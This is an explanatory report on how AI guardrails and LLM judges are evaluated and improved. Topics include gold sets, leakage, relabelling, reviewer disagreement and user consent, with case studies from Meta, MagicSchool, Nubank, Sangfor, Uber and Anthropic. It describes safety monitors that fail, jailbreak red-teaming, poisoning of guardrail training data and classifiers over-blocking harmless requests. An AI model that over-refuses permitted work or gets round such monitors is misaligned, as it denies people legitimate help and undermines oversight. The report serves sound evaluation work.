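Copies accumulate easily in a benchmark. The main part of Pal and colleagues' public benchmark, for example, contains 2,076 messages, mostly written by a language model or built from templates, but only 1,725 different ones. If a model were trained on a random half and tested on the other, some of the test messages would probably also be in its training data.

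Splitting the cases by date is another safeguard. If the guardrail learns from cases up to August and is tested on cases from September, the test resembles its real job of judging new messages. A search for near-duplicates is still needed, since a spam campaign may run across both months.

Leakage can also occur without training. Some guardrails are language models that read the policy each time they judge a turn, so an example in the policy text is effectively training data. Once version 13 quotes the landlord letter, that case can no longer show how well such a guardrail handles disguised threats. The case is still a good regression item, because the guardrail ought to get it right. To test whether the clarification works, the team needs new cases with different people, grievances and kinds of fiction.

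Repeated tuning also leaks the test set, though more slowly, because each time engineers inspect its errors and adjust the policy wording, the wording fits those items a little better. On the Uber benchmark, a list of permitted requests raised accuracy to 93.2%. Pal and colleagues then studied the remaining errors and refined the list, which raised accuracy to 95.9%. Part of such a gain may come from fitting the inspected items, so they also checked held-out examples. For the production system, they separate a discovery pool, which anyone may study for ideas, from the pools used to decide whether to accept a change.

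### Relabelling and retirement

A policy change can alter a guardrail's score even if its decisions stay the same. Pal and colleagues measured this with messages that combined a legitimate request and a forbidden one, such as a normal booking followed by an instruction to send data to a stranger. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. Changing these messages' labels from forbidden to permitted lowered overall accuracy from 95.6% to 88.6% and raised the share of permitted messages wrongly blocked from 3.6% to 17.1%.

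After a policy change, a team should relabel every item that the new wording could affect, along with a random sample of the rest in case the change affects more items than expected. The record should keep each old label with its policy version, since the label was correct at the time. Software may not prompt anyone to relabel. In Datadog, changing the labelling form leaves existing labels as they are, so one export can mix answers to two questions.

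To compare guardrails over time, a team has to test them all on the same items and under the same policy version. The parcel team rotated through several test sets, and at one point its system's accuracy seemed to have fallen from 81.1% to 77.3%. The drop disappeared when the team ran all versions on the same set. A team can only make this check if it keeps old guardrail versions working, which costs little compared with a new round of expert labels.

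Items also become outdated. A gold set may contain attacks on a feature that no longer exists, slang that nobody uses, or rules that the company has dropped. Removing such items is reasonable, but someone other than the guardrail's developers should approve it, because an item that the guardrail keeps failing can look outdated to developers who are responsible for the score. In a regression set, an item that every version has passed for two years may still be worth keeping if the original failure was serious.

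### When reviewers still disagree

Adjudication suits the landlord case because a gap in the policy caused the disagreement. It also suits mistakes, such as a reviewer overlooking a message. But even with a clear rule and all the context, experts may still disagree about whether a bitter joke amounts to a threat. Forcing a majority label in such cases makes a close call look settled.

Suppose a gold set has 450 clear items and 50 on which experts split, and compare two guardrails:

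| | Correct on clear items | Matches majority on split items | Overall score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guardrail A | 430 of 450 | 20 of 50 | 90% |
| Guardrail B | 420 of 450 | 35 of 50 | 91% |

B has the higher overall score, but it makes 30 clear mistakes and A makes 20, so most organisations would be better off with A. Reporting the two groups separately shows this. Training can also use disagreement between experts, for instance by giving a target of 0.6 to an item that three of five experts called a violation.

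Even when reviewers' disagreement is kept in the data, the live system still has to take a single action on each turn. Keeping the disagreement also requires more labels, because when there are only two and they differ, reviewers may be evenly split on the item or one of them may have been careless. A sensible compromise is to collect two labels on everything and five on the items where those two differ. Better categories can also reduce disagreement. Markov and colleagues report that dividing categories by severity, for example separating threats against a group from insulting stereotypes about it, led to much less disagreement among OpenAI's labellers.

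### OpenAI's moderation system of 2022

OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier is an early, well-documented example of using labeled production traffic to improve the model that handles that traffic. Random samples contain few serious violations, so its designers used active learning, in which the current model helps choose which examples people label next.

The team first drew a large random sample of production text, masked possible personal details and scored the remaining text with the latest model. It then selected three groups of examples for labelling. The first was chosen at random to keep part of the data close to real traffic. The second had scores above a threshold, which made them likely violations. The third had scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain.

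To test the method, the team first trained two models on the same 6,000 public examples. They then gave each model three rounds of about 2,000 new labelled production examples, chosen by active learning for one model and at random for the other. About 40% of the actively chosen examples broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the actively chosen examples and 0.03% of the random ones. At those rates, 2,000 labels yield about 13 hateful threats with active learning and fewer than one with random selection. The model trained with active learning improved more in every category.

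Real traffic was far more useful than public data. One model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored only 0.063 for self-harm on a production test set, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised it to 0.621.

Auditors checked labelling quality on targeted samples because nearly all randomly chosen examples would have been harmless. For each category, they reviewed ten examples that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the model had rated as likely violations. This can reveal both false alarms and misses, but not violations that neither the labeller nor the model identified. Twenty examples per category also give only a rough estimate of labelling quality.

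The team also looked for wrong labels in its training data. It split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to check the other half's labels. Auditors examined some of the disagreements, and if more than 30% of those labels were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed examples.

OpenAI did not release its production test set, for privacy and legal reasons. In *New and improved content moderation tooling*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) announced a public test set made from web text. Outsiders could therefore check the classifier, but only on material unlike the traffic it was built for.

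### Comparing GPT-4 with policy experts

A year later, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described a way to improve a policy by comparing labels. Policy experts write a rule and label a small gold set. GPT-4 then reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguous wording, and revise the rule. They repeat this until they are satisfied, and can then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper model.

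A wrong answer from the model can be useful in this process. If GPT-4 had called the landlord letter permissible fiction, the experts might have found the gap in version 12 before any reviewer saw the case. OpenAI said the method shortened policy development from months to hours, but a fast process can still produce bad labels.

After several rounds, the experts have adjusted the wording to fit those few examples, so the model's agreement with them is weaker evidence than it looks. They need a second gold set that nobody has used for revision. OpenAI warned that training can bias a model's judgments and said that people should keep checking them.

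### Guardrails that read the policy

The 2023 method used a general-purpose model, and developers have since built guardrails for this purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two downloadable models that judge text against a written policy the developer supplies with it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the models were developed from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which let OpenAI update a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier.

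Labelled data is still useful alongside these models. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was right 46.3% of the time on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. On complex tasks, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better.

Newer guardrails take the same approach in smaller or more flexible forms. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model that answers one yes-or-no question at a time about a text or image. It scored 91.3% on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, in a test with fine-grained categories. *SingGuard* (2026) requires the model to choose only among the rules active in the policy it receives. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) offers a fast mode for screening and a slower one that explains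 which categories a turn violates, so a reviewer can check the reasoning. These projects used different tests, so their scores can't be used to rank them against each other or against OpenAI's models.

The model's name alone doesn't identify the version of such a guardrail in the evaluation record. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* describes running Shieldstral on Bluesky posts by asking ten questions about each post, one per type of harm, and taking the highest score above 0.5. Llama Guard, another guardrail in the comparison, classified posts using its built-in policy unless the researchers replaced that policy. Changing a question, the policy text or the cutoff can alter the results even if the model stays the same, so the record should include all three.

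Guardrails that read the policy also allow a new kind of test. A team can take a turn that one version of the policy allows and another forbids, and run it under both. A guardrail that gives the same answer each time is relying on its training rather than the policy text. Labels stored with their policy versions provide these test cases without extra work.

### Retraining on reviewed traffic

Several recent systems continuously feed reviewed production cases back into the software. *SHERLOCK* (2025), which covers fraud and other risks in online shopping, uses reviewers' corrections as training data. Retraining starts automatically when the seven-day average of its main performance measure drops by 5%. Over 90 days, performance recovered after each retraining and reached a new high. The rise could partly reflect easier cases, so the best check is to keep the old version running on the same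 traffic.

Such retraining can entrench the blind spots described in the previous section. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system that sorts images and text for review. To address this problem, the system records how each item reached its reviewer and its chance of being selected for an audit. In tests on the next period's data, retraining on a controlled selection of past examples, rather than a random one, lowered the share of misses at a fixed setting from 17.73% to 13.29%.

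Auditors still review every case in the parcel system, so their decisions provide labels without extra work. When at least five similar errors accumulate, the team revises a rule or two and tests the change on old cases. But the auditors see the software's suggested answer while they work, so they may sometimes agree with it because they are following it. The system scored 77.3% on a held-out set of 1,462 cases, only slightly above the 76.6% that approving every appeal would have scored. Its main advantage over that rule is that it catches some of the appeals that auditors reject.

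Some papers propose a feedback loop without measuring its effect over time. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for company chatbots that learns from users' corrections, and states that feedback reduces false positives by 34% a month. At that rate, fewer than 1% of the original false positives would remain after a year. The loop may be a good idea, but the 34% figure is not evidence for it, because the experiments use synthetic data and include no month-by-month results, and the paper lists long-term deployment among the things it did not evaluate. In one of its tests, meant to resemble business use, the guardrail wrongly flagged 78.6% of safe prompts.

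### Project Lily and consent

Real conversations make the best evaluation items, but users rarely expect a stranger to read them. The clearest public example is Project Lily, an OpenAI programme in which contractors rate ChatGPT's answers in ordinary chats. It is separate from the review of safety flags. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents and real prompts, reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of people for the work.

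International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* describes contractors who read a user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and criticise several possible replies. The ratings run from one to seven and reward qualities such as less flattery and fewer emojis. One contractor said that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted each other. Each rating, like each safety label, therefore needs a record of which version of the guidelines the reviewer used.

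Contractors also have instructions to escalate chats that raise safety concerns. These escalations could include violations that the guardrail missed, but OpenAI could use them to estimate the guardrail's miss rate only if it knew each chat's chance of reaching a contractor and how often contractors notice a problem.

The setting that makes chats available for this work is on by default for personal accounts, including paid ones, and off for business and education accounts. Users can turn it off, but the change applies only to later conversations. When Cox asked whether OpenAI had ever told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page with a notice that people may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* found that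 this notice was at least two years old.

So OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but in a place where few users would look. Some of the prompts that Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep their contents secret, which suggests that the users who wrote them didn't know about the practice. Two days after the article appeared, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about their privacy (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Anthropic told 404 Media that people review Claude chats for model improvement only if the user has opted in.

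Permission to review a flagged chat doesn't automatically include permission to reuse it. According to OpenAI's help page on consumer data, authorised people may read chats for abuse investigations, user support, legal matters and model improvement, but the opt-out applies only to model improvement. A reviewer may therefore read a flagged chat from someone who has opted out, but the company should not add it to the training data. The page does not specifically mention using chats to test guardrails. A company should establish whether it may do so before it builds a gold set, and store the answer with each item.

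### Removing personal details

Contractors on Project Lily don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it first runs chats through a version of Privacy Filter, its model for masking names, addresses, account numbers and other personal details. On the page introducing the filter, OpenAI reports that the model found 98% of such details in a standard test. If each chat contained five such details and misses were independent, about one chat in ten would still reveal at least one (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096).

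OpenAI writes that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references, especially in short texts, and that it "is not an anonymization tool". A person's job, village and rare illness may identify them even if the filter removes every name. Some tasks in Project Lily came with a summary of the user's past chats, which could include where they lived. Such a summary can undo much of the masking, so evaluation records should include one only if the label depends on it.

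Masking can also remove the evidence that a safety label depends on. In OpenAI's example, an email from Maya Chen to Jordan, the filter replaces both names with the same placeholder. If it did that to a threatening letter about a deposit, a later reviewer might not be able to tell whether the person who kept the deposit is the person being threatened. Using a consistent false name for each person would preserve the relationships, and shifting all the dates by the same amount would preserve the time between events. A second reviewer should confirm that the label still fits the altered text.

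Regression sets need to last for years, which is longer than personal data should be kept. OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days after a user clears them, unless it has already separated a de-identified copy from the account or must keep them for security or legal reasons. Datadog keeps reviewed conversations for 90 days by default, or longer if the customer's general retention period is longer. A team can instead write a new message that poses the same difficulty and delete the original. Experts then have to label the new message, and it can't be used to estimate error rates on real traffic.

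Opt-outs and deletions also affect the audit sample. If a company leaves out business accounts and everyone who has opted out, their turns cannot be selected, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. People who turn the setting off may discuss more sensitive matters than those who leave it on. The company can still publish an error rate, but it should say which users the rate covers and what share of all traffic they produce.

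## Results observed in deployed review and evaluation systems

Few organisations publish how their error rates changed after they began feeding reviewers' decisions back into their guardrails and LLM judges. The fullest account comes from Meta, where Luo and Gao draw on two and a half years of data from chatbots that answer customers for businesses. They study conversation quality rather than rule violations, but the same review process could work for a queue of flagged outputs.

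### Meta's blind first review

The chatbots answer from a merchant's own catalogue, price list and written procedures. When a conversation goes badly, Meta needs to know whether it or the merchant can fix the problem. If the chatbot failed to give a delivery time that the merchant had supplied, Meta counts this as a model failure and can work on the model. If the merchant never supplied the delivery time, Meta counts this as a knowledge gap and can only ask for the information. Judges and reviewers label whole conversations because a single turn doesn't show, for example, that the chatbot has asked for the same order number twice.

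An LLM judge and a human reviewer independently label each sampled conversation, and the reviewer can't see the judge's answer. If they agree, their label stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer reads both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them.

Meta then renews the gold sets with audited cases and uses them to test both reviewers and new versions of the judge. To test reviewers, it places some gold items in the normal queue without telling anyone. A disagreement may count against the judge, but it can also lead to more training for the reviewer or a clearer guideline.

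Over four audits, the judge's net detection rate (recall minus false positive rate) rose a great deal:

| Audit | Model failures | Knowledge gaps |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Fourth | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human workflow at the fourth audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

At the first audit, the judge was no better than chance at finding model failures, although Meta had been using it for more than a year. If the chatbots had improved by 10 percentage points, the judge's figures would have shown them getting about 0.2 points worse.

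Nobody had noticed how poorly the judge performed, partly because people were correcting its mistakes, which kept the final labels usable and made the judge seem helpful. Staff had also tested its components separately, and each looked acceptable. The judge combines many narrow checks, such as for invented facts or skipped procedures, and reports a model failure if any of them fails. If ten checks each wrongly failed 5% of sound conversations, together they could fail 40% of them. Luo and Gao don't say that this caused the poor result, but it illustrates why the combined verdict needs its own test.

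Measuring how often reviewers agreed would not have exposed the problem either. Luo and Gao point out that when reviewers who nearly always answered "no failure" start to find more failures, their agreement can fall while their labels improve.

By the fourth audit, the judge did better than the human workflow on knowledge gaps and slightly worse on model failures. A model may be better suited to finding knowledge gaps because this involves checking a conversation against a long list of business facts. But the paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences. The human workflow also used the judge, so the figures don't show how well people would do alone.

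### People and the judge together

A separate comparison does include people working alone. It covers two chatbots, and each conversation was judged on whether the customer's task was completed, so precision here is the share of conversations marked "completed" that were in fact completed. The net detection rates in the last column can be calculated from the other three figures.

| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Net detection rate |
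|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot A, judge | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% | 0.40 |
| Chatbot A, human | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% | 0.38 |
| Chatbot A, both | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 0.62 |
| Chatbot B, judge | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 0.46 |
| Chatbot B, human | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot B, both | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% | 0.57 |

For chatbot A, the judge overlooked many completed tasks, while the human reviewers marked many unfinished ones as completed. When only one of them made a mistake, they disagreed and the task was reviewed again. Part of the improvement may also come from the stronger reviewer who settles disagreements.

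The samples may have been small, since the percentages for chatbot A fit a sample of 78 conversations or a multiple of 78. With 78, the combined workflow would have labelled only five more conversations correctly than the judge did alone. Luo and Gao had no significance tests for this comparison and call the combined workflow's lead descriptive.

The audits also led to changes among the human reviewers. Tests every two weeks led to more than 70 reassignments. After investigations into poor results, reviewers' recall for failed conversations rose from 58% to 80% on one product, and recall for knowledge gaps rose from 24% to 81% on another. Investigations start when a reading is unusually low, so recall would probably have recovered somewhat by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the 57-point rise unless the samples were tiny.

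### The plateau and the missing control group

Luo and Gao also tracked one chatbot in one locale continuously for about four and a half months. The judge's net detection rate rose by 0.55 for model failures and by between 0.17 and 0.28 for three other measures. The human reviewers' rate rose by between 0.11 and 0.16, so the gap between the reviewers and the judge narrowed on all four measures.

The improvement then stopped. Over the next ten weeks, nearly every reading stayed within 0.05 of where it had been, and the judge lost 0.07 on knowledge gaps, about two-fifths of its earlier gain. After that, the reviewers' labels always matched the auditors'. Luo and Gao treat this as a breakdown in the measurement rather than as perfect reviewing. They are probably right, since reviewers who had been making mistakes for months are unlikely to have all stopped at once. More likely, the two sets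 of labels were no longer independent.

Luo and Gao do not claim that the feedback process caused the gains. During the same months, Meta rewrote guidelines, released new judges, trained reviewers and changed the audit sample, and no comparable group worked without the feedback. The reviewers and the judge also shared guidelines and gold labels, so a clearer guideline could have improved both. Some of the judge's rise may even have come from experts revising the audited labels along the way. Still, the rise from zero to 0.55 is large, and a company benefits a lot from discovering that its judge is as poor as this one was at the start.

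*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes another company that, like Meta, found such a problem late, this time in a telecom system that turns questions into database queries. The system's deployed LLM judge agreed with people at a kappa of only 0.04, barely better than chance. Better prompts raised this to 0.37 at most. Using three stronger judges and accepting only unanimous verdicts raised it to 0.79 and left about one case in ten for people to decide.

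### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool's AI tools for schools produce millions of messages a month. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how the company's LLM judges came to flag so many harmless replies that analysts could hardly find the real failures. Each judge checks for one kind of fault, such as mishandling a student in crisis, praising excessively or breaking off mid-reply.

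The flags go to analysts who decide whether to change the product. The flags don't block replies, and a separate system checks messages in real time. A missed flag therefore doesn't let a harmful reply through, but it can leave the cause of that reply in the product for longer.

The company's judge models reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. When a second model re-examined those failures, it did not confirm 94% of them. This shows that most flags depended heavily on which model was judging, though some of the unconfirmed failures may have been real ones that the second model missed. In one incident, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to spend time establishing that the replies had not become worse.

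MagicSchool made three changes. It ran many of the judges up to five times on the same reply and sent the case to the main queue only if every run failed it. It chose the judge model separately for each kind of fault. It also narrowed most of the rubrics so that a reply failed only for a clear and serious fault. For example, the old rubric for flattery could fail a reply for three phrases of praise. The new one fails a reply only if it has at least five such phrases close together and the praise has visibly displaced educational content.

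The team compared the old and new judges on 2,482 invented test cases. The old judges produced 4,002 flags, of which staff confirmed 24 as failures, a precision of 0.6%. The new judges produced 88 flags, of which staff confirmed 43, a precision of 48.9%.

This is a big improvement, but the precision in analysts' daily work is probably not 48.9%. The team chose the final settings based on their results on the same 2,482 cases and had no separate test set. People read all 88 new flags, while fixed rules dismissed some of the 4,002 old ones. Rohlfs and colleagues also left out five judges of whether a reply follows instructions, because none reached an acceptable flag rate.

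The kind of failure matters too. Of the 43 confirmed flags, 30 concerned replies that were cut off or malformed. The four judges in the most serious category, which includes student safety, produced only ten flags in all. The overall precision therefore says little about how well the system finds dangerous replies. (A table caption in the paper describes the 20 flags for incomplete answers as correct, but the main text calls them false. The main text must be right, because those 20 and the other 30 would already exceed 43.)

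### What 100% capture of severe cases shows

A judge can raise its precision by flagging only the most obvious failures. To check whether the new judges were missing severe failures, the team wrote 570 examples of them, such as a reply that comments on a student's essay but ignores a disclosure of self-harm in it. The new judges caught all 570. The old ones had caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the fault.

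Each judge had only 12 to 79 examples. At 95% confidence, the true capture rate for similar cases could still be as low as 73.5% with 12 out of 12 correct, or 95.4% with 79 out of 79.

Even these limits apply only to failures as obvious as the ones in the set. The team kept an example only if people and several language models agreed it was a clear failure, which removed the cases that judges were most likely to miss. For the most serious category, the team also rejected any settings that missed even one example. A perfect score in that category was therefore a condition for deployment rather than an independent finding.

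The test is still useful for catching faulty rubrics. It led the team to reject a proposed student-safety rubric that passed a reply in which the AI answered an academic question and ignored the student's distress. Without such a test set, a team trying hard to reduce false alarms might have deployed that rubric.

A rule that flags a reply only when every run fails it is most likely to miss moderate failures. If a single run flags such a failure 80% of the time and the runs are independent, five runs will all flag it only 33% of the time. But repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes. On three of the most serious faults, going from one run to three cut flags by only about 40%. MagicSchool records cases where the runs disagree and gives them lower priority, so analysts could sample them to check for missed failures. Rohlfs and colleagues write that the rule would not suit a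 system that has to protect users in real time.

### Customer support at Nubank

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, has linked judges' scores to what customers say. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that three analysts labelled each conversation and explained their decisions. An optimisation program then used the majority labels and explanations to rewrite the judges' instructions.

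Accuracy on held-out test conversations rose on all four tasks reported. It rose from 58% to 73% on whether the agent had checked a card's delivery data, and from 78% to 82% on failures to replace a card. On a third task it rose from 69% to 89%, but that test had only about 27 conversations, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 78%.

Different judge models also agreed with each other much more under the new instructions. On card replacement, two OpenAI models that had agreed no better than chance reached a kappa of 0.75, and another pair reached 0.95. But the judge the team had tuned was still wrong on 18% of the test conversations for this task.

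Nubank then compared successive versions of its card-delivery agent in live A/B tests with customers. Versions in which the judges found fewer failures also tended to get better customer ratings. The best version raised the bank's satisfaction score, which is based on how willing customers are to recommend the service, by 37 points. Because these were A/B tests, the agent itself very likely caused the rise. The judges' contribution is unclear, since later versions could also track a delivery and order a new card, while the original could only search help pages or transfer the customer to a person.

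The link between judges' scores and satisfaction also varied by product. For debt management, the failure rate fell by 3.5 points, while satisfaction rose by 40. For credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 11 and 15 points, but satisfaction rose by 4.5. Nubank can use the judges to choose between versions of one agent, but it can't predict from the size of a fall in failures how much satisfaction will rise. Satisfaction is also a poor measure for a guardrail, since someone who wants help making a threat will be unhappy when the guardrail works.

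### Guardrails followed over time

The closest example of a guardrail that improves through human feedback comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports six rounds of retraining between April and June 2026. In each round, security staff confirmed a type of harmful message that the guardrail was missing, and software then produced new training examples and retrained the guardrail. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process.

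Each round fixed the problem that had prompted it. On messages seeking help with gambling, for instance, the guardrail's F1 score rose from 60% to 99%. Scores on earlier problems stayed high. Scores ended higher on five of six general safety tests and less than half a point lower on the other. The process solved 14 of 15 problems in two months. Staff took over the remaining problem, an attack in a language with little training data, after the process failed twice to fix it.

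The training rounds improved the guardrail much less on problems that nobody had found yet. Three rounds of training on other threats raised the gambling score only from 52% to 60% before gambling had its own round. A guardrail can therefore perform very well on confirmed failures and still miss new kinds.

Jiang and colleagues described a problem in which a model learns only from cases it has already flagged. Sangfor partly avoids this because its staff also collect cases the system missed, drawing on customers, their own attacks on the system and clusters of traffic unlike the training data. Ming and colleagues kept a person at the start of each round because this makes it harder for an attacker to feed the guardrail misleading examples.

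Pal and colleagues at Uber report error rates from live use of several agents, with rates below 1% for wrongly blocked messages and below 2% for wrongly allowed ones. They calculated these rates from examples with known or independently adjudicated labels. They note that a rising block rate is only a reason to investigate, since it could mean more attacks or more mistakes.

The rate of wrongly allowed messages was below 2% across live traffic, but a determined attacker might succeed more often. When Uber was choosing a model for the guardrail, the one it later deployed let through 15% of a general set of attacks and 5% of ordinary off-topic requests. The live rate may be lower because live traffic contains easier cases or because the guardrail has improved since then.

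AI companies mostly report how often their classifiers act. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's system against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) refused 0.38% of production traffic, while its successor refused 0.05%. On the invented service's 10,000,000 turns, refusals would fall from 38,000 a day to 5,000. A classifier could also refuse less by missing more attacks, so the team had people attack the new system for more than 1,700 hours. They report that no single attack got detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. This is better evidence about misses than traffic alone, though it doesn't measure recall for real users.

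Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology questions diverted to a less capable model. The company then rewrote the rules of the classifier behind these diversions, with advice from inside and outside experts, and retrained it. In testing, diversions fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no figure.

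Some reductions in wrongly blocked requests come from changing the policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, and attributes part of this to a decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities. A classifier that stops blocking requests because the policy now allows them hasn't necessarily become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

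### Looking for misses in live conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) looked for cases that a mental health chatbot's safety classifier had missed. It covers 20,000 real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. An LLM judge read conversations four times, and psychologists reviewed those that at least one run had flagged but the classifier had not. One flag was enough because overlooking a suicidal user would be much worse than reading an extra conversation. MagicSchool required every run to agree because its analysts had too many flags.

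Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the judge or classifier had decided. They looked for users who had mentioned suicide or self-harm and received no crisis information from either the classifier or the model. They found none, so the study used the rule of three to put the upper limit for such failures at 3 in 600, or 0.5% of all conversations. That limit would allow up to 100 failures among the 20,000 conversations. If only 400 of the 20,000 had involved suicide or self-harm, the system could have failed in a quarter of them.

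Regular human review can also find faults in the rubric. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge that evaluates short explanations of why a service recommends something. At least three people label about 300 of these texts every week. During a large online test, the judge always stayed within the range of human disagreement, but reviewers repeatedly found problems that the rubric didn't cover. The judge could apply the rubric as well as people did and still miss those problems. The permitted range also widens when people disagree more, so a confusing rubric makes it easier for the judge to stay within that range.

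In *RE-AD* (2026), a language model checks people's labels as they work. According to the paper, labellers accepted and corrected 82% of the errors the model pointed out during a month of use, and dismissed the rest. This acceptance rate is weaker evidence than an independent check, because people sometimes accept wrong suggestions. Labellers could ignore the suggestions and carry on, which reduced the pressure to agree.

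### Comparison with the models and experiments

The deployments measured different things, so their percentages can't be used to rank them:

| System | Main measure | Compared with | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Net detection rate of judge and reviewers | Audited labels on sampled conversations | Four audits; one chatbot for about seven months |
| MagicSchool | Precision of flags | Staff checks on invented cases | One comparison, before and after |
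| Nubank | Judge accuracy and customer satisfaction | Majority of three analysts; customer surveys | Eleven versions of one agent |
| Sangfor | F1 on each new threat | Labelled test sets, mostly from live traffic | April to June 2026 |
| Uber | Wrongly blocked and allowed messages | Known or adjudicated labels | Not stated |
| Anthropic, biology | How often the classifier acts | The launch version | One update |
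| Mental health chatbot | Missed crises | Clinicians' labels | 20,000 conversations |

Several results support the warning against correcting measurements with old error rates. If Meta's chatbots had improved by 10 points around the time of the fourth audit, the judge, with a net detection rate of 0.55, would have measured an improvement of 5.5 points. Correcting that figure with the third audit's rate of 0.33 would have raised it to nearly 17. MagicSchool's judge changed far more in a day than Meta's did between those two audits, so even a monthly audit would have been too slow. Rerunning a fixed gold set after every model upgrade would probably have caught the change.

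MagicSchool's new judges raised 98% fewer flags but found more confirmed failures. If reviewers spent three minutes on each flag, they would need about 200 hours to read the original flags on the test cases and 4.4 hours to read the new ones. In the threshold examples, fewer flags always meant fewer violations caught, because those examples assume that only the threshold changes. MagicSchool also changed the models and rubrics, and made some of the rubrics stricter about the failures it cared about most. A company with an overloaded queue should therefore try to improve the guardrail before it accepts more misses.

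The experiments on rare targets found that a majority vote can make misses worse when most people share a bias. Meta's combined workflow did better than people or the judge alone. This fits that finding because people and the judge often made different mistakes, and a disagreement led to another look instead of a vote. The results don't show whether the workflow would do as well on violations as rare as those in a flag queue, since about a third of chatbot A's conversations in the task-completion comparison were positive cases.

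The results from these deployments include neither accuracy by hour of the shift nor how long flags waited, so they can't be used to test the assumptions about tired reviewers or long waits. Meta's reviewers improved over several months, but they could still have made more mistakes at the end of each day.

Meta's blind first review follows from the experiments on automation bias, but Meta had no comparison group whose reviewers saw the judge's label first. A company could make that comparison with little extra work by showing the label to a random half of its first reviewers and auditing both halves the same way.
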